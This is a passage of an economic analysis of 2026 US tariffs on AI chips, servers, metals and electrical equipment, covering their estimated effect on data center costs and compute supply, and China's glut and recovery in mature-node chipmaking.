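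The July tariffs seem to have spared servers too. In October, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members would pay a tariff on servers, was still warning about the cost of a future one. If its members had been paying a double-digit tariff since July, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) would surely have mentioned it among its main findings.

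The government owes importers $166 billion for the tariffs that the court struck down. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that the government had repaid more than $115 billion by August, and that lawyers in a class action asked a court in November to make refunds automatic for more than 330,000 importers. Little of this money will lower the cost of AI compute, because chips and servers were exempt, and refunds for power supplies or cooling equipment go to whoever imported them, even if a data center paid the tariff through a higher price.

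### A tariff drawn around two chips

The Supreme Court's decision left intact Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports judged to threaten national security. Unlike a dumping case, a Section 232 action doesn't require evidence that imports have injured American producers. The Commerce Department began a Section 232 investigation of semiconductors in April 2025. In December, it reported that the United States used about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactured only about 10% of the chips it needed.

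The department recommended a narrow tariff at once and a broader one after trade negotiations. Trump signed the narrow one, Proclamation 11002, on January 14, 2026, and it took effect the next day. The text, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25% tariff on certain computer processing units and computer parts. They must contain a logic chip that falls into one of two technical windows:

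| | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| First window | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s |
| Second window | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s |

Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can exchange with its memory each second. Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure that US export controls also use. Its formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

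added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the speed on a datasheet, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS or TFLOPS). The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

Two further rules affect the result. If a chip can work with numbers of several sizes, the highest TPP counts. And only the speed for dense calculations counts, which matters because Nvidia's headline figures often assume "sparsity," a shortcut that skips some of the zeros and doubles the speed. Nvidia's datasheet for the H200, for example, lists 3,958 TFLOPS for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. Without it, the speed is 1,979 TFLOPS, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The same calculation for four accelerators, using their makers' datasheets, gives:

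| Accelerator | Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | First |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Second |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Neither |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Neither |

The tariff doesn't cover the older H100 or the newer, much more powerful B200. The H100 does arithmetic as fast as the H200 and is left out only because its memory is slower. The B200 is above both of the tariff's performance windows. The H200 NVL, a slower version of the H200 for ordinary air-cooled servers, also seems to be left out, because its total processing performance (TPP) is about 13,400, just below the first window.

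These narrow limits were deliberate. The White House fact sheet released with the proclamation, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, gives the H200 and the MI325X as its examples of taxed chips.

### Chips on their way to China

A change in export policy helps explain the choice of chips. In the same week, the Commerce Department set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must test them first, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to cross the Pacific twice to reach a Chinese buyer. The 25% tariff applies when the chip enters the United States for testing.

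Trump had already said that the government should receive 25% of these sales. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) concludes that the tariff was probably designed to collect that share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country. Importers can often claim a tariff refund, known as drawback, when they re-export the goods. The proclamation rules this out, because otherwise the government would have to return the money when the chips left for China.

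The tariff on a chip with an import value of $30,000 (a round number for illustration) would be $7,500. If Nvidia earned its usual margin of about 75% on the chip, it could pay the whole tariff and still have a margin of about 50%. It could also charge Chinese buyers more, since they have few comparable alternatives. There is no public evidence of how Nvidia and its buyers divide the cost.

The tariff probably has very little effect on the world's total supply of AI compute. If it discouraged a Chinese company from buying an H200, chipmakers could use the scarce memory and packaging in another accelerator for someone else. The export rules may affect who gets accelerators more than the tariff does. To grant a license, the Commerce Department must find that the United States has enough of the chip and that making it for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for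 American users. The second condition would be hard to meet in 2026 if officials applied it strictly, because TSMC had no spare leading-edge capacity.

### Who can claim an exemption

A chip that falls into one of the windows still pays nothing if it stays in the United States for an approved purpose. The proclamation lists seven end-use exemptions:

- US data centers,
- repairs and replacements,
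- research and development,
- startups,
- consumer electronics outside data centers, including gaming, workstations and cars,
- civil industrial uses outside data centers, such as factory robots,
- the public sector.

The Secretary of Commerce can add other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

The first exemption does not cover every US data center. The proclamation defines a US data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or making synthetic data. At 1,000 watts per chip, 100 megawatts could power up to 100,000 accelerators, though in practice servers and cooling use some of that power. A 40-megawatt data center is too small to qualify, even if it runs only AI. A 300-megawatt site might also fail to qualify if its owner replaced old servers with H200s without drawing more power,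 or if most of the site ran ordinary cloud services.

Many of the buyers that this definition excludes could use another exemption. A university could use the one for research and development, and a city government could use the one for the public sector. The startup exemption covers any "emerging growth company," a securities-law term that can include companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The buyer most likely to pay the tariff is an established company, such as a bank, that runs routine AI services in its own small data center.

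Even the bank could avoid the tariff by buying B200s, so the 100-megawatt rule matters little while the tariff covers only two kinds of accelerator. The rule could become expensive if the government taxed more kinds, and CCIA wants the government to remove it for that reason.

Importers claim an exemption by choosing a code on the customs form. The official guidance from US Customs and Border Protection, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), provides one code for taxed chips, one for products outside the technical windows and one for each of the seven exempt uses. The code determines whether a $100,000 shipment incurs a $25,000 tariff, according to *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* by the customs broker Joffroy.

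The January guidance did not specify what evidence an importer needs for an exemption. White & Case notes that for other imports whose tariff depends on their use, such as farm machinery, CBP requires documents showing how the buyer used the goods. A distributor that imports H200s before finding a buyer would have more trouble providing such documents. It could pay the tariff, or claim an exemption and risk a bill later if the chips went to a customer that did not qualify. The proclamation lets the Commerce Department introduce formal certificates of end use.

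### How much trade the tariff misses

Importers paid almost none of this tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units they brought into the United States in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25% tariff on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion, more than four times Intel's CHIPS Act grant.

The technical windows probably protect more of this trade than the data center exemption, which Hsiao credits. Most accelerators sold in 2026 are newer than the H200, and those with the B200's specifications would owe nothing even if the exemption disappeared. If a tenth of the imports by value contained an H200 or an MI325X, that tenth would have owed about $3.6 billion without the exemption, and the rest nothing. To tax the rest, the government would have to widen the windows as well as end the exemption.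 Importers declare the two kinds of relief under separate codes, so customs data by code would show how much each one covers.

CCIA uses import data to argue that servers are already getting more expensive without a tariff. The number of processing units imported from Mexico, where many companies assemble servers, fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose 3.5-fold. In the first eight months of 2026, the number was 24% lower than a year earlier. These counts are a poor measure of AI compute, because a customs "unit" can be a small office server or a large machine with many accelerators. Computing power per unit may have risen much faster than value per unit, so the total computing power imported from Mexico could have grown quickly while the number of units fell.

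The current chip tariff has therefore had almost no effect on the supply or price of accelerators for American data centers. Its main drawback may be the uncertainty it creates. In the proclamation, Trump told the Commerce Department to report on the market for data center chips by July 1 so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. The department had not published a report by late August, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). A company ordering servers for 2028 can't be sure they will enter the country tariff-free, because the government is considering a wider tariff without the exemption.

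### Steel, aluminum, copper and electrical equipment

Data centers have no such exemption from the tariffs on metals, which were also imposed under Section 232 and so remained in force after the Supreme Court's decision. Trump doubled the rate on steel and aluminum to 50% in June 2025. A 50% tariff on many copper products, but not refined copper, took effect in August. According to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, data centers use steel and aluminum in the building's shell, server racks, power housings and cooling equipment, and copper in cables, switchgear and backup power systems.

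At first, products that merely contained steel or aluminum paid the tariff on the value of the metal inside. The White House's *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* changed this from April 6, 2026. The tariff now applies to the full value of the product, but at a lower rate for many goods:

| Imported product | Tariff on full value |
|---|---|
| Made almost entirely of steel, aluminum or copper | 50% |
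| Made substantially of these metals | 25% |
| Certain industrial machines and electrical grid equipment | 15% through 2027, then 25% |
| Goods in the groups above made abroad with only American metal | 10% |

National Law Review reports that for some products, the tariff applies only if their steel, aluminum, and copper content meets a 15% threshold by weight. The government also removed hundreds of products from the tariff list, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs* (2026).

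For a data center, the third row matters most. It includes transformers, panel boards and conduit, as Construction Owners' *Steel at 50%, Copper Surging* (2026) reports from figures by a contractors' association. Whether the new rule costs a buyer more depends on how much metal the equipment contains. Let V be the value of a product and m the share of that value that the old tariff covered. The old tariff was 0.5 · m · V and the new one is 0.15 · V, so the two are equal when

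m = 0.15 / 0.5 = 30%.

The tariff on a $2 million transformer with $800,000 of taxable metal has fallen from $400,000 to $300,000, while the tariff on one with only $400,000 of taxable metal has risen from $200,000 to $300,000. If the 25% rate takes effect in 2028 as planned, the tariff on either transformer will be $500,000, which gives developers a reason to import equipment before then.

Builders who buy American steel and aluminum still bear some of the tariffs' cost. American mills pay no tariff, but they can charge more when imports are expensive, and Ken Simonson, the contractors' association's chief economist, says they have. Construction Owners' *Tariffs Push Nonresidential Construction Costs Up 3.2% in 2025* reports that producer prices rose by 30.5% for aluminum mill shapes and 17% for steel mill products in 2025. A steel shortage is unlikely to delay many data centers, because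 American mills are using only about 77% of their capacity, according to White House figures.

### What the metal tariffs add to the cost of AI compute

Tariffs are estimated to add about 3% to 10% to the cost of building a data center, excluding the computers. The real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield expects them to raise project costs by 3.1–3.4% in 2026 if labor and other costs stay the same, according to Bisnow's *Rising Tariffs, Data Center Growth Set To Drive Up Construction Costs* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey put the increase at more than $1 million per megawatt, or roughly 10% over 2024, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Costs Surge Amid Tariffs Driving Projects Overseas*. McKinsey's figure included the general tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down, so it is probably too high for current rules, although the July tariffs have restored part of that cost.

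Estimates for electrical equipment fall between the two. In March 2025, an analyst at the research firm Wood Mackenzie expected the tariffs announced by then to raise prices by 8–9% for power transformers, 6–7% for switchgear and cable, and 3–4% for circuit breakers, according to Fortune's *Trump loves AI but tariffs ramp up data center costs* (2025). Those figures are out of date because the rate on steel and aluminum doubled a few months later. Data centers use 60% of the electricity in Santa Clara, California. The city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, later budgeted $6.7 million for tariffs on a $116 million substation and $6.8 million on a $123 million one, or about 6% each.

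These percentages are smaller once the cost of the computers is included. CCIA assumes that computing equipment makes up 78% of a data center's cost, which leaves 22% for the building and its electrical systems. A 3.4% increase in the cost of that part raises the total by 0.7%, and a 10% increase raises it by 2.2%. If developers with fixed budgets bought less of everything, AI compute growing 2.5-fold a year would make up the loss in about three days in the first case and nine in the second.

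Developers have not bought less so far. ConstructConnect's *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly* (2026) reports that $81.5 billion of data center projects started in the United States in the first half of 2026, more than the record $72.5 billion in all of 2025. Higher prices inflate these totals, but not by nearly enough to explain the increase. The construction boom has also pushed up the price of electrical equipment, so tariffs did not cause all of that price rise.

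The tariffs could do more harm through delays than through higher prices if they push developers toward manufacturers with longer waiting lists. CRE Daily reports that developers are trying to buy more from American manufacturers, which often lack the capacity to supply them. A 100-megawatt data center might cost $1 billion to build and hold 50,000 accelerators at $35,000 each. A 3.4% rise in the building cost would add $34 million. If the accelerators were ready but had to wait a month for a transformer, newer chips would become about 3.3% better value during that month, at the recent pace of improvement. On $1.75 billion of chips, that is a loss of about $58 million, in addition to a month of lost work.

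## The proposed wider tariff on chips and servers

The tariffs on metals and electrical equipment add at most a few percent to the cost of an AI data center. A broad tariff on chips and servers could add about 15%, because it would tax the computers as well as the building. The Trump administration has been preparing one since January 2026, but by December 6 it had not announced a rate, a starting date or a list of taxed products.

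### How the plan developed in 2026

The January proclamation that taxed the H200 and a few similar chips called that tariff Phase 1. According to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026), much broader tariffs could follow a round of trade negotiations, with a tariff offset to give relief to companies that invest in American chip production. In April, the administration reported on its talks with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. With the Commerce Department's July review of data center chips overdue, companies planning data centers were "working from an assumption rather than a settled rule," according to The Next Web.

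On August 27, Politico reported that the tariff might cover products containing chips, including laptops, game consoles and data center servers. Its report relied on eight unnamed sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Four of them said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to limit each company's duty-free imports based on how much it had promised to produce in the United States. Officials had also indicated privately that the exemption for data centers might end. They were discussing a phase-in period, and the plan could still change substantially.

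Lutnick confirmed the main idea on September 2, telling CNBC, "If you build here, you don't pay," as quoted in Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). He said companies that don't build in the United States should expect to pay. He compared the plan to the administration's drug policy, which gave tariff relief to companies that make innovative medicines in the country. The next day, South Korea's presidential office said no details were final, according to Yonhap's *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026).

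### The inquiry into excess capacity

In March, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a second route to a tariff on servers by starting Section 301 investigations of 16 economies. It suspected them of building more factories than their markets could support and exporting the surplus goods. The resulting duties would partly replace those the Supreme Court struck down, according to Reuters' *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs* (2026).

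On November 25, USTR (2026) found against 14 of the 16 economies. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists the proposed maximum rates, including 15% for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, 18% for Malaysia and Thailand, 20% for China and 35% for Vietnam. None of these rates has taken effect. USTR is accepting comments until January 5, 2027, and will begin hearings on January 25.

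The draft tariff for Taiwan would exempt most AI hardware. It leaves out semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them. 羅 reports that the exemptions also include servers, storage, network switches, raw materials, goods that the United States would struggle to buy elsewhere, and goods whose taxation could hurt the whole economy.

Mexico is the main country on which USTR has not yet issued a finding. It shipped $80 billion of servers to the United States in 2025, according to CSIS. If USTR later proposed a 15% tariff on Mexico without the exemption it drafted for Taiwan, the tariff on that volume would total $12 billion a year.

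An excess-capacity tariff makes little sense for AI hardware because chips and memory are in short supply. Even for industries with a real surplus, Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to solve the overcapacity problem. For accelerators, the larger risk is a new tariff under Section 232.

### How building in the United States earns duty-free imports

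An agreement with Taiwan, which the Commerce Department announced on January 15, the day after the proclamation, is the best guide to how the offset might work. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, Taiwanese chipmakers that build plants in the United States would get a duty-free import allowance under any future Section 232 tariff. The allowance would be up to 2.5 times a plant's planned capacity during an approved construction period and up to 1.5 times its capacity once it is finished.

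For a company with both kinds of plant, the natural reading is

Q = 2.5 · K + 1.5 · B,

where Q is the duty-free allowance, K the capacity under construction and B the completed capacity. Imports above Q would pay a reduced rate.

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells 100,000 wafers' worth of chips a month to American customers and starts building a US fab for 20,000. During construction, it can import 50,000 duty-free. When the fab opens, the allowance drops to 30,000, but the fab makes another 20,000, so the company can still supply 50,000 without paying a tariff. To avoid the tariff on all 100,000, it would need US capacity for 40,000 wafers a month, or 40% of its American sales.

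Lutnick has said that the agreement called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production to the United States, a much larger demand because it covers chips sold everywhere. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called it "impossible" in February, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

Under the formula, a fab earns a larger import allowance before it opens than after, so a company with higher costs in the United States has a reason to finish construction slowly. The government can limit this incentive by approving only a short construction period.

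TSMC would probably have more allowance than it needs for accelerators. Its second and third Arizona fabs are under construction, and if each is planned for 20,000 wafers a month, TSMC would earn an allowance of 100,000 wafers a month. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, by Hsiao's count. If all of that had been spent on B200s at $35,000 each, it would have bought them at a rate of about 8.2 million a year. At 19 chips per wafer, their logic dies would take about 36,000 wafers a month, a little more than a third of the allowance.

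Importers would have good reason to use the allowance on accelerators first. One wafer's worth of B200s sells for about $665,000, so a 25% tariff on them would be about $166,000. The same tariff on the bare processed wafer would be about $4,250.

But the allowance belongs to the chipmaker, while the company importing a server may be an assembler or a cloud provider. The server also contains South Korean memory and many cheaper chips from other countries. The public terms do not specify whether customs officers would have to match each chip to its maker's allowance. If they did, an importer could owe a tariff on the memory inside an accelerator whose processor was exempt. CSIS expects the cost to be minimal if companies that commit to American manufacturing are exempt, since Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud companies have all made such commitments.

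The government already runs a similar system for polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells and chip wafers. Polysilicon duties began on December 4, and a company can claim relief for the products and quantities in its onshoring plan if the Commerce Department has accepted the plan, according to Newsroom America. Using the same system for chips would give officials wide discretion over which companies pay the tariff.

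### What CCIA assumed

The most widely quoted estimates of the tariff's cost come from CCIA, a trade group whose members include large technology companies that would pay it. In June, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) estimated the cost of a 25% tariff on chips and servers with no exemption for data centers. CCIA doubled its estimate in October.

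| | June estimate | October estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026–2030 | 2027–2031 |
| Effective tax on data center construction | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Planned US spending | $2.25 trillion | About $4.5 trillion (implied) |
| Spending at risk | $450 billion | $900 billion |
| Cost per year | $90 billion | $180 billion |
| Jobs at risk | 243,000 | 474,000 |

The June spending base is the consulting firm McKinsey's forecast of $2.7 trillion for 2025–2030, minus a sixth to remove 2025. The October figure in the table assumes that CCIA again estimated that 20% of planned spending was at risk. The estimate doubled because the industry now plans to spend much more, while the expected damage per dollar stayed the same.

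CCIA calculates the tax by multiplying computing equipment's share of a data center's cost (78%), the share of that equipment that is imported (80%), and the tariff rate (25%).

0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6%

The 80% figure is the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70–90%, and the full range gives a tax of 13.7% to 17.6%. CCIA assumes buyers pay nearly all of the tax because they have no American alternative.

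The June estimate of lost investment depends on how three groups of builders would respond. CCIA assumes that

- large cloud companies paying from their own funds (60% of spending) would delay or move 10% of their plans,
- developers that rely on debt, such as CoreWeave (30%), would delay, move or cancel 40%,
- everyone else (10%) would delay or move 20%.

The weighted average is 6% + 12% + 2% = 20%. These responses are assumptions, and more than half of the total comes from the middle group. CCIA argues that a 15.6% cost increase would use up most of the profit on a typical debt-financed project. That is plausible if rents stay fixed, but rents can rise when computing power is scarce, as H100 rents did in spring 2026.

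CCIA then treats each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost GDP. Most of the equipment is imported, which should make the GDP loss smaller, but CCIA offsets this by counting the profits that American designers earn on chips made abroad. Nvidia would still earn those profits if it sold the same chips to another country.

Import data support the size of CCIA's tariff bill better than its estimate of canceled projects. If imports of processing units continued at their early-2026 pace, a 25% tariff on them would cost $72 billion a year, close to the $70 billion CCIA calculated in June before accounting for cancellations. The October base implies about $140 billion a year. Imports would have to average roughly twice their early-2026 level through 2031 to reach that amount, which is a reasonable forecast while spending is growing this fast.

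Other estimates vary widely. CSIS's brief, which CCIA funded, starts from the same McKinsey forecast but counts only the value of the chips. It estimates that a 100% tariff would add $1.44 trillion, or 53%, to the cost of the buildout, so a 25% tariff would add 13%. That calculation appears to apply the tariff to every chip, although the brief puts the imported share at 60%. If only that share were taxed, a 25% tariff would add 8%. CSIS's earlier article, *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, estimated that current and proposed tariffs would add $75–100 billion over five years, less than a third of CCIA's June figure of $351 billion.

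ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* covers the whole economy. It estimates that a 25% chip tariff would reduce purchases of information and communication technology by 26% and U.S. GDP by a cumulative $1.6 trillion over ten years. In that estimate, purchases fall by about 1% for each percentage point of tariff. CCIA assumes a stronger response, with planned investment falling by about 1.3% for each 1% increase in cost.

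### Servers from Mexico

CCIA also argues that servers are already becoming too expensive to tax. It found that 9% fewer processing units were imported from Mexico in 2025 than in 2019, at 3.5 times the average value, and that the value more than doubled again in the first eight months of 2026. The trade group warns that taxing imports because their prices have risen would create a price spiral.

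The decline in units is partly a shift to Taiwan, so fewer servers from Mexico do not necessarily mean fewer servers in total. CSIS reports that Mexico supplied about 70% of American server imports between 2019 and 2022, but by 2025 Taiwan had overtaken it, supplying $86 billion.

A higher value per server also doesn't mean that computing power costs more. From 2019 to 2025, the total value of these imports from Mexico rose about 3.2-fold (0.91 × 3.5). If performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for accelerators, it rose about 11-fold over the same period, and the imported computing power would have grown about 35-fold. This figure is rough because many of the servers in 2019 had no accelerators, but it suggests that servers became more expensive mainly because each one provided far more computing power.

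According to the Mexican data, a tariff charged as a percentage of value would collect 3.5 times as much from the average machine in 2025 as in 2019, so an exemption for servers is worth more to data centers every year.

### How much computing power the tariff would cost

If data center builders have a fixed budget and the tax raises their costs by 15.6%, they can buy 1/1.156 = 86.5% as much as before, a loss of 13.5%. Supply growing 2.5-fold a year makes up that loss in about 1.9 months.

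More generally, let τ be the tax, p the share that sellers pass on and b the increase in budgets. Purchases change by a factor of

(1 + b) / (1 + p · τ).

The table applies this formula to several cases, along with CCIA's assumed 20% cut. The last two rows use milder versions of the tariff that CCIA modeled in June, with full pass-through and fixed budgets.

| Case | Change in US purchases | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 1.5-fold growth |
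|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass-through, fixed budgets | −13.5% | 1.9 months | 4.3 months |
| Sellers absorb half | −7.2% | 1.0 months | 2.2 months |
| Budgets rise by 7.8% | −6.7% | 0.9 months | 2.1 months |
| Budgets rise by 15.6% | 0% | None | None |
| CCIA's assumed response | −20% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months |
| 10% tariff instead of 25% (6.2% tax) | −5.8% | 0.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 25% tariff with servers exempt (4.7% tax) | −4.5% | 0.6 months | 1.4 months |

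Budgets have risen before to cover higher prices. Microsoft's $190 billion spending plan for fiscal 2027 includes about $25 billion for more expensive components, an increase of 15% over the $165 billion it would otherwise have been and almost exactly the size of CCIA's tax. A second increase of that size would be harder to pay for, because the largest cloud companies were already on track to spend more than the cash from their operations, and smaller developers depend on lenders.

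Total installed computing power would fall below its no-tariff level more slowly than new purchases would, because the tariff would not affect computers already in place. If the total would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year and the tariff cuts new purchases by 13.5%, the total would be about 8% lower than without the tariff after one year and 11% to 12% lower after two.

These are losses for the United States, and the world might lose much less. A company could put its next data center in Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries or the Gulf, all of which CCIA names as alternatives. The tariff would raise the cost of a $10 billion site in the United States to $11.56 billion, so an $11 billion site abroad would become cheaper. The company could still train models there and serve American users over the internet. World compute would stay the same unless the move delayed the project, for example because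 the foreign site had to wait longer for power.

Scarce chips could also go to other buyers. Suppose world output is fixed, 72% of it normally goes to the United States, and buyers everywhere have fixed budgets. If one simplifies by treating a data center as a single traded product, the American tax lowers the price that sellers receive to

0.72/1.156 + 0.28 = 90.3%

of its old level. Americans then pay 1.156 × 90.3% = 104.4% of the old price and buy 4.2% less, a delay of a little over half a month. Buyers elsewhere get 10.8% more, and the world total is unchanged. This case resembles late 2026, when TSMC and the memory makers could sell everything they made.

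The world would lose more if chipmakers reduced output by as much as Americans cut their purchases. A 13.5% drop in the American share of the market, which is 72%, would reduce world supply by 9.7%, or about 1.3 months of growth. The shortfall would grow every year if lower profits also led chipmakers to build fewer plants.

The tariff's design would also affect where companies assemble servers. If the government taxed chips but exempted servers, assemblers would have a reason to leave the United States, as laptop makers did after the 1991 duty on screens. Taxing servers but exempting chips would encourage American assembly. By CSIS's estimate, it would also leave about 80% of the tariff's burden in place, because most imported chips arrive inside other products.

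### Whether the threat wins factories

The administration responds that the tariff threat has already brought chip production to the United States. In September, Lutnick said that the country had secured $1.2 trillion of investment in domestic chipmaking, and that its share of world production was heading from less than 2% toward 40% and could reach 50% by the end of Trump's term. On December 6, he used similar percentages for the share of chips consumed in the United States that are made there, which is a different measure, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*.

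The starting point of less than 2% is hard to reconcile with other figures. Lutnick's department reported in December 2025 that the United States fully manufactured about 10% of the chips it needed, and CSIS puts the US share of world capacity at about 12%. A figure near zero would be accurate only for leading-edge chips, and only before TSMC opened its first Arizona fab.

Much of the investment predates the tariff plan. ITIF's *Short-Circuited* (2025) counted $540 billion of chip and electronics projects announced between 2022 and May 2025 and credited the CHIPS Act with stimulating investment. Some of those pledges, including TSMC's $100 billion in March 2025, came after Trump took office, but the Commerce Department did not begin its chip investigation until April. If Lutnick's total counts the same kinds of projects, about $660 billion was announced after May 2025.

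Companies had other reasons to make those later pledges. In July 2025, Congress raised the tax credit for fabs to 35% and kept the deadline to start construction by the end of 2026. Demand for AI chips also grew far beyond what TSMC could make, and that alone was enough to make it expand on a large scale. TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan, more than it plans abroad, and the American tariff threat gives it no reason to build those.

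The threat probably had more influence on where companies build. The Commerce Department credits the January agreement for TSMC's July pledge of another $100 billion, and the timing fits. But if the fabs TSMC had already begun would earn enough allowance to cover its American sales, the fabs it added in July would not reduce its tariffs further. The added allowance could still help TSMC if American demand for all its chips grows several-fold, or if it expects the government to change the formula. Smaller Taiwanese companies have more to gain from new plants because they have little American capacity. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in September that companies other than TSMC were planning another $20 billion.

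A tariff is also more likely than a subsidy to relocate capacity, because it makes foreign plants less profitable without making American ones cheaper to build. In the earlier example, a fab worth $22 billion would cost $18 billion in Taiwan or $20 billion in the United States. If a tariff reduced the Taiwanese fab's earnings by $3 billion, its profit would fall from $4 billion to $1 billion, and the company would build in the United States for a profit of $2 billion. Total capacity would be the same as without the tariff, but the company would have $2 billion less to put toward its next fab.

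Now suppose the fab would earn only $19 billion. Without a tariff, the company builds it in Taiwan for a profit of $1 billion. With the tariff, it would lose $2 billion in Taiwan or $1 billion in the United States, so it builds nothing. Higher chip prices in the American market could make the fab profitable, but data centers would pay those higher prices.

If the tariff were imposed soon, buyers would also pay it for years before they had an American alternative, because most of the promised fabs will open in the late 2020s and 2030s. CSIS proposes exempting data center chips for five years, then phasing in tariffs as American capacity, measured in wafers per month, reaches agreed milestones. Companies would still have a reason to build, as long as they believed the government would eventually impose the tariff.

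## China's surplus of older-generation chips

Unlike a tariff, which raises chip prices, a subsidy could lower them if it led companies to build more factories than their customers needed. China's expansion in older-generation chips is the clearest test of this because it produced a glut. By late 2026 most of the surplus had disappeared, and demand from AI data centers was one of the main reasons.

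### From glut to shortage

US export controls slowed China's progress at the leading edge and pushed its foundries toward older processes. TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) reports TrendForce's forecast that China's share of the world's mature capacity would grow from 29% in 2023 to 33% by 2027. China's share is higher in the newer part of this market. Particle.news' *AI Buildout Supercharges China’s Chip Industry at Semicon China* reports that SEMI's Chinese branch puts it at 37% of 22–40-nanometer capacity in 2026 and expects 42% by 2028. Chinese companies have about 22% of capacity on 8-inch wafers, the older and smaller size that many power chips still use, according to 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席！* (2026).

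During the glut, chip prices in China collapsed and the world's mature fabs ran at well below 80% of capacity, according to Hutcheson's *China’s IC Market Flooding*. SMIC, China's largest foundry, ran at around 80% at its low point in 2024. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) reports that it reached 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 95.8% a year earlier. SMIC's smaller rival Hua Hong has been running above its rated capacity, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu.

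The recovery extends beyond China. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) forecast that the ten largest foundries would use nearly 90% of their 8-inch capacity in 2026, up from around 80% in 2025. AI servers have increased demand for power chips, while TSMC and Samsung have been closing 8-inch lines to focus on more profitable work. Some of the demand may be temporary, because makers of televisions and computers have also been buying chips early.

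Foundry prices have also risen. SMIC's average revenue per wafer rose about 11% in a year to $1,008, although 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) attributes part of the increase to a change in product mix. Huxiu reports that several mature-node foundries raised prices by 10–45% in 2026. The Taiwanese foundry UMC expects larger and broader increases in 2027 than in the second half of 2026, according to 财联社's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026). Industry sources cited in Liu's *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (2026) expect the supply squeeze to last longer than the chip shortage that followed the pandemic.

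Some overcapacity remains. SMIC's managers see weak demand for phone chips and cheaper consumer chips and are moving capacity from those products to chips that support AI hardware, according to *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026). *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) reports that CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou, still has negative gross margins. It sells chips for less than they cost to make, even in a strong market.

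A new price war is possible if demand falls short of the 12-inch capacity now under construction, nearly 70% of which is Chinese. Prices could fall a long way, judging by SMIC's accounts. In the third quarter the company had revenue of $3.19 billion and production costs of $2.24 billion, including $0.95 billion of depreciation on buildings and machines it had already bought. A 30% price cut would eliminate its gross profit. But SMIC would still cover its production costs other than depreciation until prices had fallen by almost 60%, so it would have a reason to keep its fabs running through a long slump.

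### Why mature lines cannot make accelerators

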